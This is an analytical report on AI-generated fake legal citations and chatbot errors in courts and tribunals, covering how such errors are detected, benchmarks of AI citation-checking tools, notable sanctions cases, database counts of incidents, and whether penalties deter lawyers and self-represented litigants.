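Unlike in *Mata*, where the airline's lawyers had a professional reason to check for errors, nobody had such a reason to check the chatbot's answer to Moffatt. The error came to light because Moffatt acted on the answer and asked for the money, which led an airline employee to compare the answer with the actual policy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, receipts from which the loss could be calculated, and access to a tribunal that charged $125 and did not require a lawyer. Without the screenshot, the airline could have disputed what the chatbot had written.

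The opposite error would have been much harder to discover. If a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that no discount existed, the passenger would have paid the full fare and never applied for a refund, so there would have been no rejected application to reveal the mistake.

The money probably meant little to Air Canada, but the tribunal posted its decision online and the story spread internationally. McMillan's lawyers therefore advised companies in similar disputes to "strongly consider settling out of court". A company that settles pays the customer who complained, but other customers never learn that the chatbot was wrong. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that the same failure would have affected everyone who asked Air Canada's chatbot the same question. Nothing in Rivers's decision indicates that the airline looked for these other customers.

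## Why are invented citations caught when other errors pass?

An invented case is easy to disprove because anyone who looks up its citation finds nothing or a different case. Court procedure also gives several people a reason to check the citation.

Five conditions help courts catch invented citations. A reader can check the citation against a public index, the opponent gains by checking, a judge has to read the filing, a named person has signed it, and the court publishes the outcome. Catching a fake requires only the index and one person who uses it, either the opponent or the judge. The signature matters afterwards, when the court decides whom to hold responsible, and publication mainly informs people outside the case.

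### Who looks the cases up

No free index of American decisions is complete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, looked up 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs on CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, and found no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A failed search on a free site therefore doesn't prove that a case is fake. The commercial databases can usually settle the question, but a search may cost up to $100, a serious obstacle for self-represented litigants. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

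An opponent who finds an invented case weakens the other side's argument and sometimes gets paid for the work. Law360's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that awarded a plaintiff's lawyer fees for dealing with invented citations in the defendant's motion. The court let the defendant refile the motion without the invented citations, but not with new authorities in their place. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers noticed that six cases in the borrower's opening brief did not exist. The borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors and then cited more nonexistent cases, bringing the total to 23.

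Still, opponents often miss them. In another New York appeal, the judges themselves noticed at least three cases that seemed invented and ten more that misrepresented the law. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that one judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised this. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a court that criticised a lawyer for failing to detect the other side's fakes before a hearing, and objected to being left as "the last line of defense". Looking up every case costs the client money, and a lawyer who already knows the area may answer the argument without reading the decisions it cites. The other side may not have to pay for that work, either. An article on Xira reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court declined to award the opposing lawyers any fees.

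Judges must read a filing to rule on it, but they can do that without looking up each case. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them. In one Texas brief, the only real case was one the opponent had supplied.

Outsiders' knowledge of these cases depends on what courts publish and what others collect. UNC Law Library found that by 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss suspect citations, and Westlaw on 797. Charlotin's database held more American cases than either. All three probably miss many cases that ended without a ruling, as may happen when a filer corrects a brief within Rule 11's 21-day grace period.

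### Five kinds of citation error

Anyone who cites a case claims that it exists, that it has a certain name, and that a certain page contains certain words or supports a certain point. Liu and colleagues sort the errors in real filings into five kinds, according to which of these claims is false.

One search of a complete index exposes an invented citation, because it matches no case. In a Nevada suit, for example, a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case.

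In a case name mismatch, the name and the citation belong to different cases. A lawyer suing Colgate-Palmolive cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc." with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Someone who checks that the number leads to a decision, but doesn't compare the names, will miss this.

A pincite is the page of a decision where the support should appear. For their test, Liu and colleagues made an incorrect one by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". The case and its name are still correct. To find the error, a checker has to get a copy with the printed page numbers, which free copies often lack, and read the page.

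A misquotation credits a real decision with words it does not contain. The plaintiff in a Colorado suit against the games company Take-Two quoted the Supreme Court decision *Chambers v. NASCO* on the power of courts to police themselves. The quotation looks right because *Chambers* is a leading decision on that power, so a checker has to search the full text to find that the words are not there.

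The last kind is a real case that the filer describes wrongly. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show exactly what the defendant said and where it came from. The decision exists but does not address how a complaint should identify the speaker's words. A checker has to read and understand the decision to discover that. Lawyers can also honestly disagree about what a decision stands for, so some descriptions are not clearly right or wrong.

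The first kind of error can therefore be checked with a search that takes seconds, while the last may take an hour of reading and still leave room for argument. Opponents and judges with limited time will tend to find the first two kinds and miss the rest.

### How well AI systems find the errors

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. Their benchmark has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

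They made non-existent citations by combining random numbers with the names of reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". They made mismatches by swapping in the name or citation of another real case, and changed page references to point to an earlier page of the same decision. A language model altered the quotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, and rewrote statements of law to make them wrong.

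Five language models then looked for the errors in 390 of the texts, both without tools and with tools for searching CourtListener and the web and reading decisions. With tools, a model could take up to 30 steps per text.

Recall is the share of the errors that a system flags. GPT-5 with search tools reached 84.4%, so it missed about one error in six. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct. A system that flagged everything would have perfect recall and poor precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single figure called F1, which is low if either of them is low:

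F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Liu and colleagues' summary gives GPT-5's recall and its F1, 55.0%, but leaves out its precision. That follows from the other two:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

Their full results confirm it, with a precision of 40.8%. Roughly six in ten of GPT-5's alarms were false.

| System | Recall without search (%) | Recall with search (%) | Precision with search (%) | F1 with search (%) |
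|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 40.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 66.9 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 | 65.0 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7 | 55.1 | 21.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8 | 76.1 | 68.8 |

Search tools raised every model's recall, but they made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B worse overall by adding false alarms. One cause was that 132 correct citations in the test texts were missing from CourtListener's index. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

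A lawyer checking a single brief before filing could tolerate GPT-5's false alarms, since each one only means looking at the case again. They would be a bigger problem for a court that screened everything it received. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were wrong, which would be extremely unusual in an ordinary batch of filings. If errors were ten times rarer and false alarms stayed just as common, only about one alarm in 15 would flag a real error.

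The last row of the table is the newest result. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Liu and colleagues ran it with the model Opus 4.8 and its own way of working, so the comparison with the other five is not exact. Three of its four alarms were correct, a large improvement, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Its recall also varied much more with the kind of error:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 with search: recall (%) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8: recall (%) |
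|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| Misquotation | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misdescribed case | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The perfect score on non-existent citations may overstate how well GPT-5 detects fakes, because a reporter that doesn't exist is a bigger clue than anything in a fake like "Varghese", which cited a real volume. But GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name, so it would probably have caught "Varghese" too.

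The order of difficulty is different for these systems than for a human reader. Software can search a long decision for an exact phrase almost instantly, so misquotations are fairly easy to detect. Liu and colleagues conclude that misdescribed cases are the hardest, but in their figures five of the six systems had the lowest recall on wrong page numbers. They attribute that low recall largely to access, since a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

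Access is only part of the explanation. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so they had nothing to look up. The fourteen set-ups tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 93% to 100% of the citations that Verma had redirected to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right topic, even if it did not support the point.

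Verma also found that models that caught more errors usually raised more false alarms. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught the fewest wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most but wrongly flagged 35% of valid citations. Some of the supposed errors may have been harmless, since legal analysts who reviewed a small sample disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels. Neither study includes a model newer than Opus 4.8, so newer models may do better.

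### When both sides file invented cases

Opposing lawyers are supposed to check each other's filings, but this check failed on both sides in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. In late 2025, the city's lawyers filed two briefs that cited a total of four invented cases, and Withers's lawyers filed one that cited two.

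Judge Sharion Aycock found the invented cases while reading the briefs to rule on them. All four lawyers in the case learned from her order of 10 December 2025 that their own filings cited invented cases. Each side could have embarrassed the other by pointing out the fakes in the brief it received, but the sanctions order mentions no complaint from either.

Two lawyers signed each brief, but none of them had checked the citations. Kathryn Williams of Texas and Kathleen Wilson of Louisiana had written the briefs with AI tools. Because they came from other states, the court's rules required each to work with a Mississippi lawyer who shared responsibility for the case. One of these local lawyers, Mark McClinton, had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. Williams's firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify what the software produced.

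Williams pointed out that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this. But the correct statements may help explain why the other side didn't object, because a lawyer who reads a familiar and correct rule has little reason to look up the case cited for it.

On 8 June 2026 Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and barred both from taking cases in that court for two years. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each and leave the case. This left the clients with no lawyers, and the March trial had already been cancelled. Aycock noted that Wilson had cited more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court two months after apologising at the Mississippi hearing.

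### Invented cases in judges' and arbitrators' decisions

A judge who signs a decision citing an invented case gives that case more authority than it had in a lawyer's brief. The judge was also supposed to catch the fake and missed it.

This happened in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026). Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft the state's brief opposing the request and then a proposed order for the trial judge. In September 2025, the judge denied Payne's request in an order that contained nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

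The proposed order was 37 pages long and the final order was 33, according to copies that Court TV obtained and Law & Crime described. Someone had evidently edited the text, but the false citations remained.

When the justices confronted Leslie about the citations at a hearing in March 2026, six months after the order, she said she did not believe they had been in her draft, which had since been revised. The justices replied that the same cases were in her earlier brief. Nine days after the hearing, she admitted that she had used AI and had not checked the cases. She also listed twelve more cases in her trial-court briefs that did not support her arguments, and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

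On 5 May the justices cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to write a new one without using a draft from either side. They did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial. They suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and admonished her office, though two of them thought the office did not deserve the admonishment.

Busy trial judges often rely on lawyers to draft orders. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reported that a judge in a Georgia divorce case adopted fake citations from such a draft. Browning, the expert in the title, expected more such cases. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders tainted by AI errors, and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised both judges, Bloomberg Government reported. Rule 11, under which lawyers face penalties for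 such errors, does not apply to judges.

Arbitrators are private decision-makers that parties choose instead of a court, and courts have little power to correct them. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned a care home's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health agency. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the care home's side had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract.

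The care home and the association representing it had a strong reason to check the sources of a decision that had cost them so much. Jeanniot's own reasoning rested on one article and four decisions. Nobody could find the article, and the citations for three court decisions led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the fourth decision, an arbitral award, did not exist. The health agency argued that the court needed an expert to conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. Judge Martin Sheehan disagreed. Because all the sources were fictitious, he concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated part of the decision, and he annulled Jeanniot's award on 22 April 2026.

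Sheehan could not have annulled the award for an ordinary mistake, because Quebec's courts may not review whether an arbitrator got the law right. Even a surprising or legally weak award stands. Sheehan also found that enforcing the deadline did not conflict with public policy. So the award might well have survived if it had reached the same result by misreading real cases. Sheehan added that an award with a less important false reference might survive too.

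### Errors with no invented case to give them away

Invented cases often lead judges and lawyers to other errors they would otherwise have missed. Cronkite News (2025) reported on an Arizona lawyer's brief in a Social Security appeal. The brief cited three decisions that did not exist, each with a case number and the initials of a real judge. In all, the court found 12 of its 19 cases to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". In Georgia, Leslie disclosed her twelve other bad citations after the justices asked about the first nine. In Mississippi, Aycock's order led one of the local lawyers to go through everything her side had filed in that court, and she found misstatements of the law and a fake quotation in other papers.

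If a brief cites only real cases but misdescribes several of them, checking that the cases exist won't reveal the errors. The opposing lawyer may object, but judges are used to lawyers arguing about what a decision means and may mistake a hallucination for ordinary advocacy.

Careful readers also miss small errors. While searching for errors that Liu and colleagues had inserted into appeal briefs, GPT-5 found more than ten that were already there, including wrong volume numbers and misspelt case names. Experienced lawyers had filed those briefs, and opponents and judges had presumably read them. The slips were probably harmless, but they show that an error can go through a federal appeal uncorrected.

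Checking a random sample of filings would give a better estimate of how many invented citations go unnoticed than counting the recorded cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) takes a similar approach to scientific papers, comparing the share of untraceable references before and after language models came into use. In court filings, this method would find invented cases but miss real ones that the filer misdescribed. If AI tools come to invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of recorded cases could fall even though courts were receiving just as many false statements of law.

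## Have sanctions reduced the number of invented citations in court?

Nobody has shown that sanctions have reduced the number of invented citations in court. The number of recorded cases grew about eighteenfold between May 2025 and November 2026, even though judges imposed some much larger penalties. The number of new cases began to fall during 2026, but Damien Charlotin, who keeps the count, attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

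### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin is a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in legal work (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

Charlotin's database, according to its own page, covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions that leave the use of AI unconfirmed.

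An entry therefore does not always involve an invented case or a penalty. Charlotin lists two examples from 2023. In April, two months before the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May, an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed a self-represented man's appeal that cited fictitious authorities, possibly from ChatGPT, and imposed no penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, downloaded the whole file on 12 October 2026 and found that only 158 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer recorded a payment of more than a dollar.

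The count is a minimum because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, disputes that ended without a written decision, and decisions that Charlotin has not found. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

### A rise until early 2026, then a fall

In *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, The Decoder put the total at 129 matters from 12 countries in about late May 2025. Later reports make it possible to work out how fast the database grew:

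| Date | Total entries | Average added per day since the previous date | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | | The Decoder |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin's database |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill AI |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 | Robert |

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports a total of 2,203 matters as of 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from 2026.

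Robert also reports 462 entries in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would bring it to about 200 by the end of December.

The fall is probably real but smaller than it appears in these figures, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. He had 712 entries at the end of 2025. By 19 October 2026 he had 939 from 2025 or earlier, about a quarter of them added in 2026. The third-quarter figure would have to grow by 23% to match the first quarter's. Late discoveries could close much of that gap, but probably not the larger one since October.

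The slower growth of Charlotin's database also suggests a fall in invented citations, but he may be searching less. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, as in Mata and the Cleveland case. A fall in decisions in mid-2026 therefore partly reflects filings made around the start of 2026.

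The type of error may also be changing. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Demir counted 933 matters, out of 2,203, that involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. These errors are harder to spot, so part of the fall may be due only to courts missing more of them.

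### What else moves the count

The number of recorded cases depends on much more than how careful filers are:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those containing fakes × share caught × share recorded

Sanctions are supposed to reduce the share of AI-written filings that contain invented citations. Even if filers checked more often, the number of invented citations could still rise if the other factors that determine it grew, and there is evidence that most of them did.

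People without lawyers have been filing more lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of the suits before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards their share averaged 16.94%, reaching 22.30% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The average number of suits they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while suits by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by 3%. The share had hardly moved in the years before ChatGPT, and adjusting for the pandemic made little difference. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the rise but does not prove it.

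More filings also show signs of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt-collection suits.

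These estimates depend heavily on the method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors by comparing filings from Charlotin's database with filings written before ChatGPT. Filings with hallucinations may have been unusually careless in other ways, so detectors calibrated on them could miss AI text that a skilled user had edited. The researchers call their estimates conservative.

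Opposing lawyers have more reason to look for invented citations than they did in 2023. Bloomberg Government reports that the biggest payments come from cases in which opposing lawyers asked the court to reimburse them for time spent on an AI-tainted filing. These awards encourage other lawyers to check citations, so sanctions can increase the number of recorded cases by helping to expose fakes that would once have gone unnoticed.

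The number of cases found also depends on how they are tracked. A librarian at UNC Law Library followed these decisions with a Westlaw alert until Westlaw changed the wording of its warnings, which stopped the alert from working. Anyone relying on that alert alone might have thought the cases had stopped.

### Who is caught

In the United States, most of the people caught have no lawyer. Vaquill AI found that 885 of 1,492 American entries, or 59%, involved self-represented litigants. The proportion in Britain is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a London barrister, classified 64% of 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involved lawyers acting for clients, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so the British total is not directly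 comparable with Charlotin's.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, examined the American lawyers in Charlotin's database, reading the court orders in 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looking up the size of each firm involved. Of the 129 firms and government offices, 90% were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

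These figures do not show that lawyers at small firms are more likely to file fake citations. Showing that would require knowing how many briefs small firms file and how many of those they write with AI. But lawyers at small firms often have less help with checking, and some, like Schwartz in the Mata case, lack access to the main legal databases.

The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI products in six and Claude in five. A year later, ChatGPT or one of its models still accounted for about half of the 117 cases involving lawyers where a tool was named, according to Vaquill AI. Between 30 and 40 of the 117 named a product sold to lawyers, so a firm that bans only ChatGPT could still get invented citations from legal products.

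Judges appear in the database too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated), a paper on public defenders, counted 16 of them among the 1,345 incidents recorded by April 2026.

Fines and suspensions are poorly suited to the largest group, self-represented litigants, who have no licence to lose and may be in court only once. Liu and colleagues note that courts have observed that these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely than others to come from first-time filers, and they contained more citations. First-time filers are unlikely to have read about a fine on a lawyer in another state, and each extra citation is another chance for a fake.

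Courts can still penalize these litigants in other ways. In June 2023, eight days before the Mata ruling, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint over two fabricated cases and misrepresented material, and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's costs. Losing the case may hurt these litigants more than a fine would, but it comes too late to make them check their citations in that case.

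### Higher maximum penalties, but not higher typical ones

In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana explained its choice of penalty for invented citations in *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac* by writing that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues quote this as typical of judges' growing frustration. Two months later, a judge in New York observed that sanctions usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government.

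Some later penalties were far higher. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. In December 2025 a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". The case appears to be *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which Vaquill AI lists as the most expensive for an American lawyer, with a total of $110,204 after a second order in March 2026.

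| Date | Case | Penalty for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca*, New York | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| November 2023 | *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| September 2025 | *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | $10,000 |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $110,204 in total |
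| February 2026 | *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | $2,500 |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| June 2026 | *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi | $1,000 to $3,500 each, and removal from the case or a two-year bar |
| November 2026 | Cleveland lawyer, Supreme Court of Ohio | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

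The largest penalties have grown, but the typical one apparently has not. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 entries for American lawyers that list an amount, counting both fines and awards of the opponent's fees. Although this figure covers the whole period since 2023, nearly all of the lawyers' entries date from 2025 and 2026. The median is also in the middle of the range that the New York judge described in April 2025.

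Judges have increasingly used nonmonetary penalties. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Suspension isn't new, however, since Colorado suspended a lawyer only five months after the Mata ruling.

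Other courts have been lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy appeal in the Seventh Circuit in which one judge found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" in a creditor's brief. The judge wanted to impose sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. A lawyer who reads about both this case and the Oregon one can't easily predict the penalty for a fake citation.

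Some fines also go unpaid. The Cleveland lawyer agreed to pay her $7,500 penalty at $250 a month. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had made no payments, Court News Ohio reports. She already owed hundreds of thousands of dollars for other failures, so another $7,500 may have made little difference to her.

Much of the variation in penalties comes from what lawyers do after someone questions a citation. Colorado suspended a lawyer who noticed the fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. The Oregon court found that deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law they supported was a cover-up. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and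 found that the seriousness of the error set a starting point, but candour, delay, concealment and blaming others often determined how severe the consequences became.

Rewarding candour helps get the record corrected sooner. But, like Castel's order in Mata, it also weakens the incentive to check citations, because a lawyer who plans to apologize at once can expect a small penalty or none.

### Rules that require checking

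Several authorities have tried to make filers check before they file instead of punishing them afterwards. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. Some ban AI-generated filings and others require filers to disclose any use of AI.

Statewide rules are at different stages:

| State | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
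| Florida | Filings must verify that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate | Adopted in May 2026 |
| California | Courts must have policies on their own use of generative AI that address hallucinated output | Adopted |
| California | Lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar |
| Texas | Anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |

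UNC Law Library describes the Florida rule, and Demir describes the other three. Vaquill AI reports that the Fifth Circuit considered requiring AI certifications in all its cases but decided against it.

Such rules would add little to the legal duty of lawyers in federal court, since Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry into every paper they sign. The rules may work better as reminders, because filers who must confirm that each authority exists will think about it at least once. That could help self-represented litigants who have never heard of a hallucinated case. But a lawyer in a hurry can sign the confirmation without checking, and Pfefferkorn expected some lawyers to certify that they understood the risk and then file invented cases anyway.

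### When checking pays

Suppose a lawyer cares only about money. Checking the citations in a brief is worth the cost when:

chance of at least one fake × chance of being caught × penalty > cost of checking

Being caught here means that someone finds a fake and the court makes the lawyer pay. If each citation has the same chance *r* of being fake, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one fake among *n* citations is:

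1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

As an example, checking a brief with 20 citations might cost $500, and the penalty might be $5,000. Liu and colleagues measured rates of 6.57% and 1.23% for different OpenAI models, and either can serve as *r*. At 6.57%, the brief has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. The average penalty for not checking is then 0.74 × $5,000, or about $3,700, multiplied by the chance of being caught. That exceeds the $500 cost of checking once the chance of being caught passes about 13%.

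At 1.23%, the chance of at least one fake is about 22%, and checking saves money only if the chance of a fake being caught exceeds about 46%. The more reliable model has therefore weakened the financial incentive to check, and the court would have to raise the penalty to about $17,000 to restore it to its original level.

The same calculation with some actual amounts shows how much the penalty matters:

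| Penalty | Chance of being caught above which checking pays, if 6.57% of citations are fake | The same, if 1.23% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (median for American lawyers) | 22% | 76% |
| $5,000 (*Mata*) | 13% | 46% |
| $15,500 (Oregon fine) | 4% | 15% |
| $59,500 (Illinois payment) | 1% | 4% |

Nobody knows the real chance of being caught. Even among American lawyers who were caught, only 27% of entries record a payment, though that figure may be too low because some entries are incomplete. If lawyers had a 27% chance of paying $5,000 once a court exposed their fakes, checking would save money at the higher error rate only if courts exposed at least half of all briefs with fakes. At the lower rate, it wouldn't save money even if courts exposed every one.

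The example leaves out several other reasons for lawyers to check. Its only penalty is money, but a lawyer can also lose the case, the client or the right to practise. If being caught also led to a suspension that cost the lawyer $50,000 in income, checking would pay at the lower error rate once the chance of being caught passed about 4%. Lawyers also read cases because it is their job and helps them argue better.

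Other simplifications make checking look more worthwhile than it is. The calculation assumes that a check finds every fake and that errors are independent, but fakes often come in groups, as they did in Mata. If the same number of fakes is concentrated in fewer briefs, a given brief is less likely to contain one. A busy lawyer may also overestimate the model's reliability, or not make this calculation at all.

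Self-represented litigants may face higher costs. If each of the 20 searches cost $100, the most a commercial database might charge, checking would cost $2,000. At the lower error rate, that is more than the expected penalty avoided by checking, even if the court were certain to catch the fake and impose a $5,000 penalty. Free databases reduce this cost but are incomplete.

Making checks cheaper can therefore do as much as raising penalties. If software cut the cost of checking from $500 to $50, checking would pay at the lower error rate even if the chance of being caught were just under 5%, instead of 46%. A court would have to raise the penalty to $50,000 to get the same effect. Charlotin has an interest in this solution because he has developed a citation checker, but the calculation doesn't depend on him.

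### Two ways to read the record

The rise in cases could mean that sanctions have failed. By Vaquill AI's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and then to 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Some lawyers continued even after a court had caught them. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited invented cases again after promising not to, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times within 30 days.

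The other reading is that there would be far more cases without sanctions. Lawyers and litigants have taken up AI very quickly, and the recorded cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described the 719 cases then known as possibly "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". Most of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared only once. This could be because a sanction usually deters the person who receives it, or because courts catch so few fakes that a lawyer who carried on would rarely be caught twice.

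Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a rough test of whether sanctions work. Large fines and suspensions mainly threaten lawyers, who are also more likely to read about them. If those penalties worked well, lawyers should make up a shrinking share of the cases. In October 2025, lawyers made up 114 of the 274 American cases involving either group in Pfefferkorn's data, or 42%. They made up about 39% of the cases that Charlotin added over the following year, judging by Vaquill AI's count. The difference is small, even though that year included the Oregon and Illinois penalties. The growth in self-represented lawsuits should also have reduced the lawyers' share, regardless of the penalties.

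This is evidence against a strong deterrent effect, but it isn't conclusive. Lawyers may have adopted AI faster than self-represented litigants, which would hide an improvement in how often lawyers check their citations. Opponents may also have started to scrutinize lawyers' briefs more closely because lawyers can afford to pay the opponents' fees. Finally, a few entries fall into different categories in the two counts.

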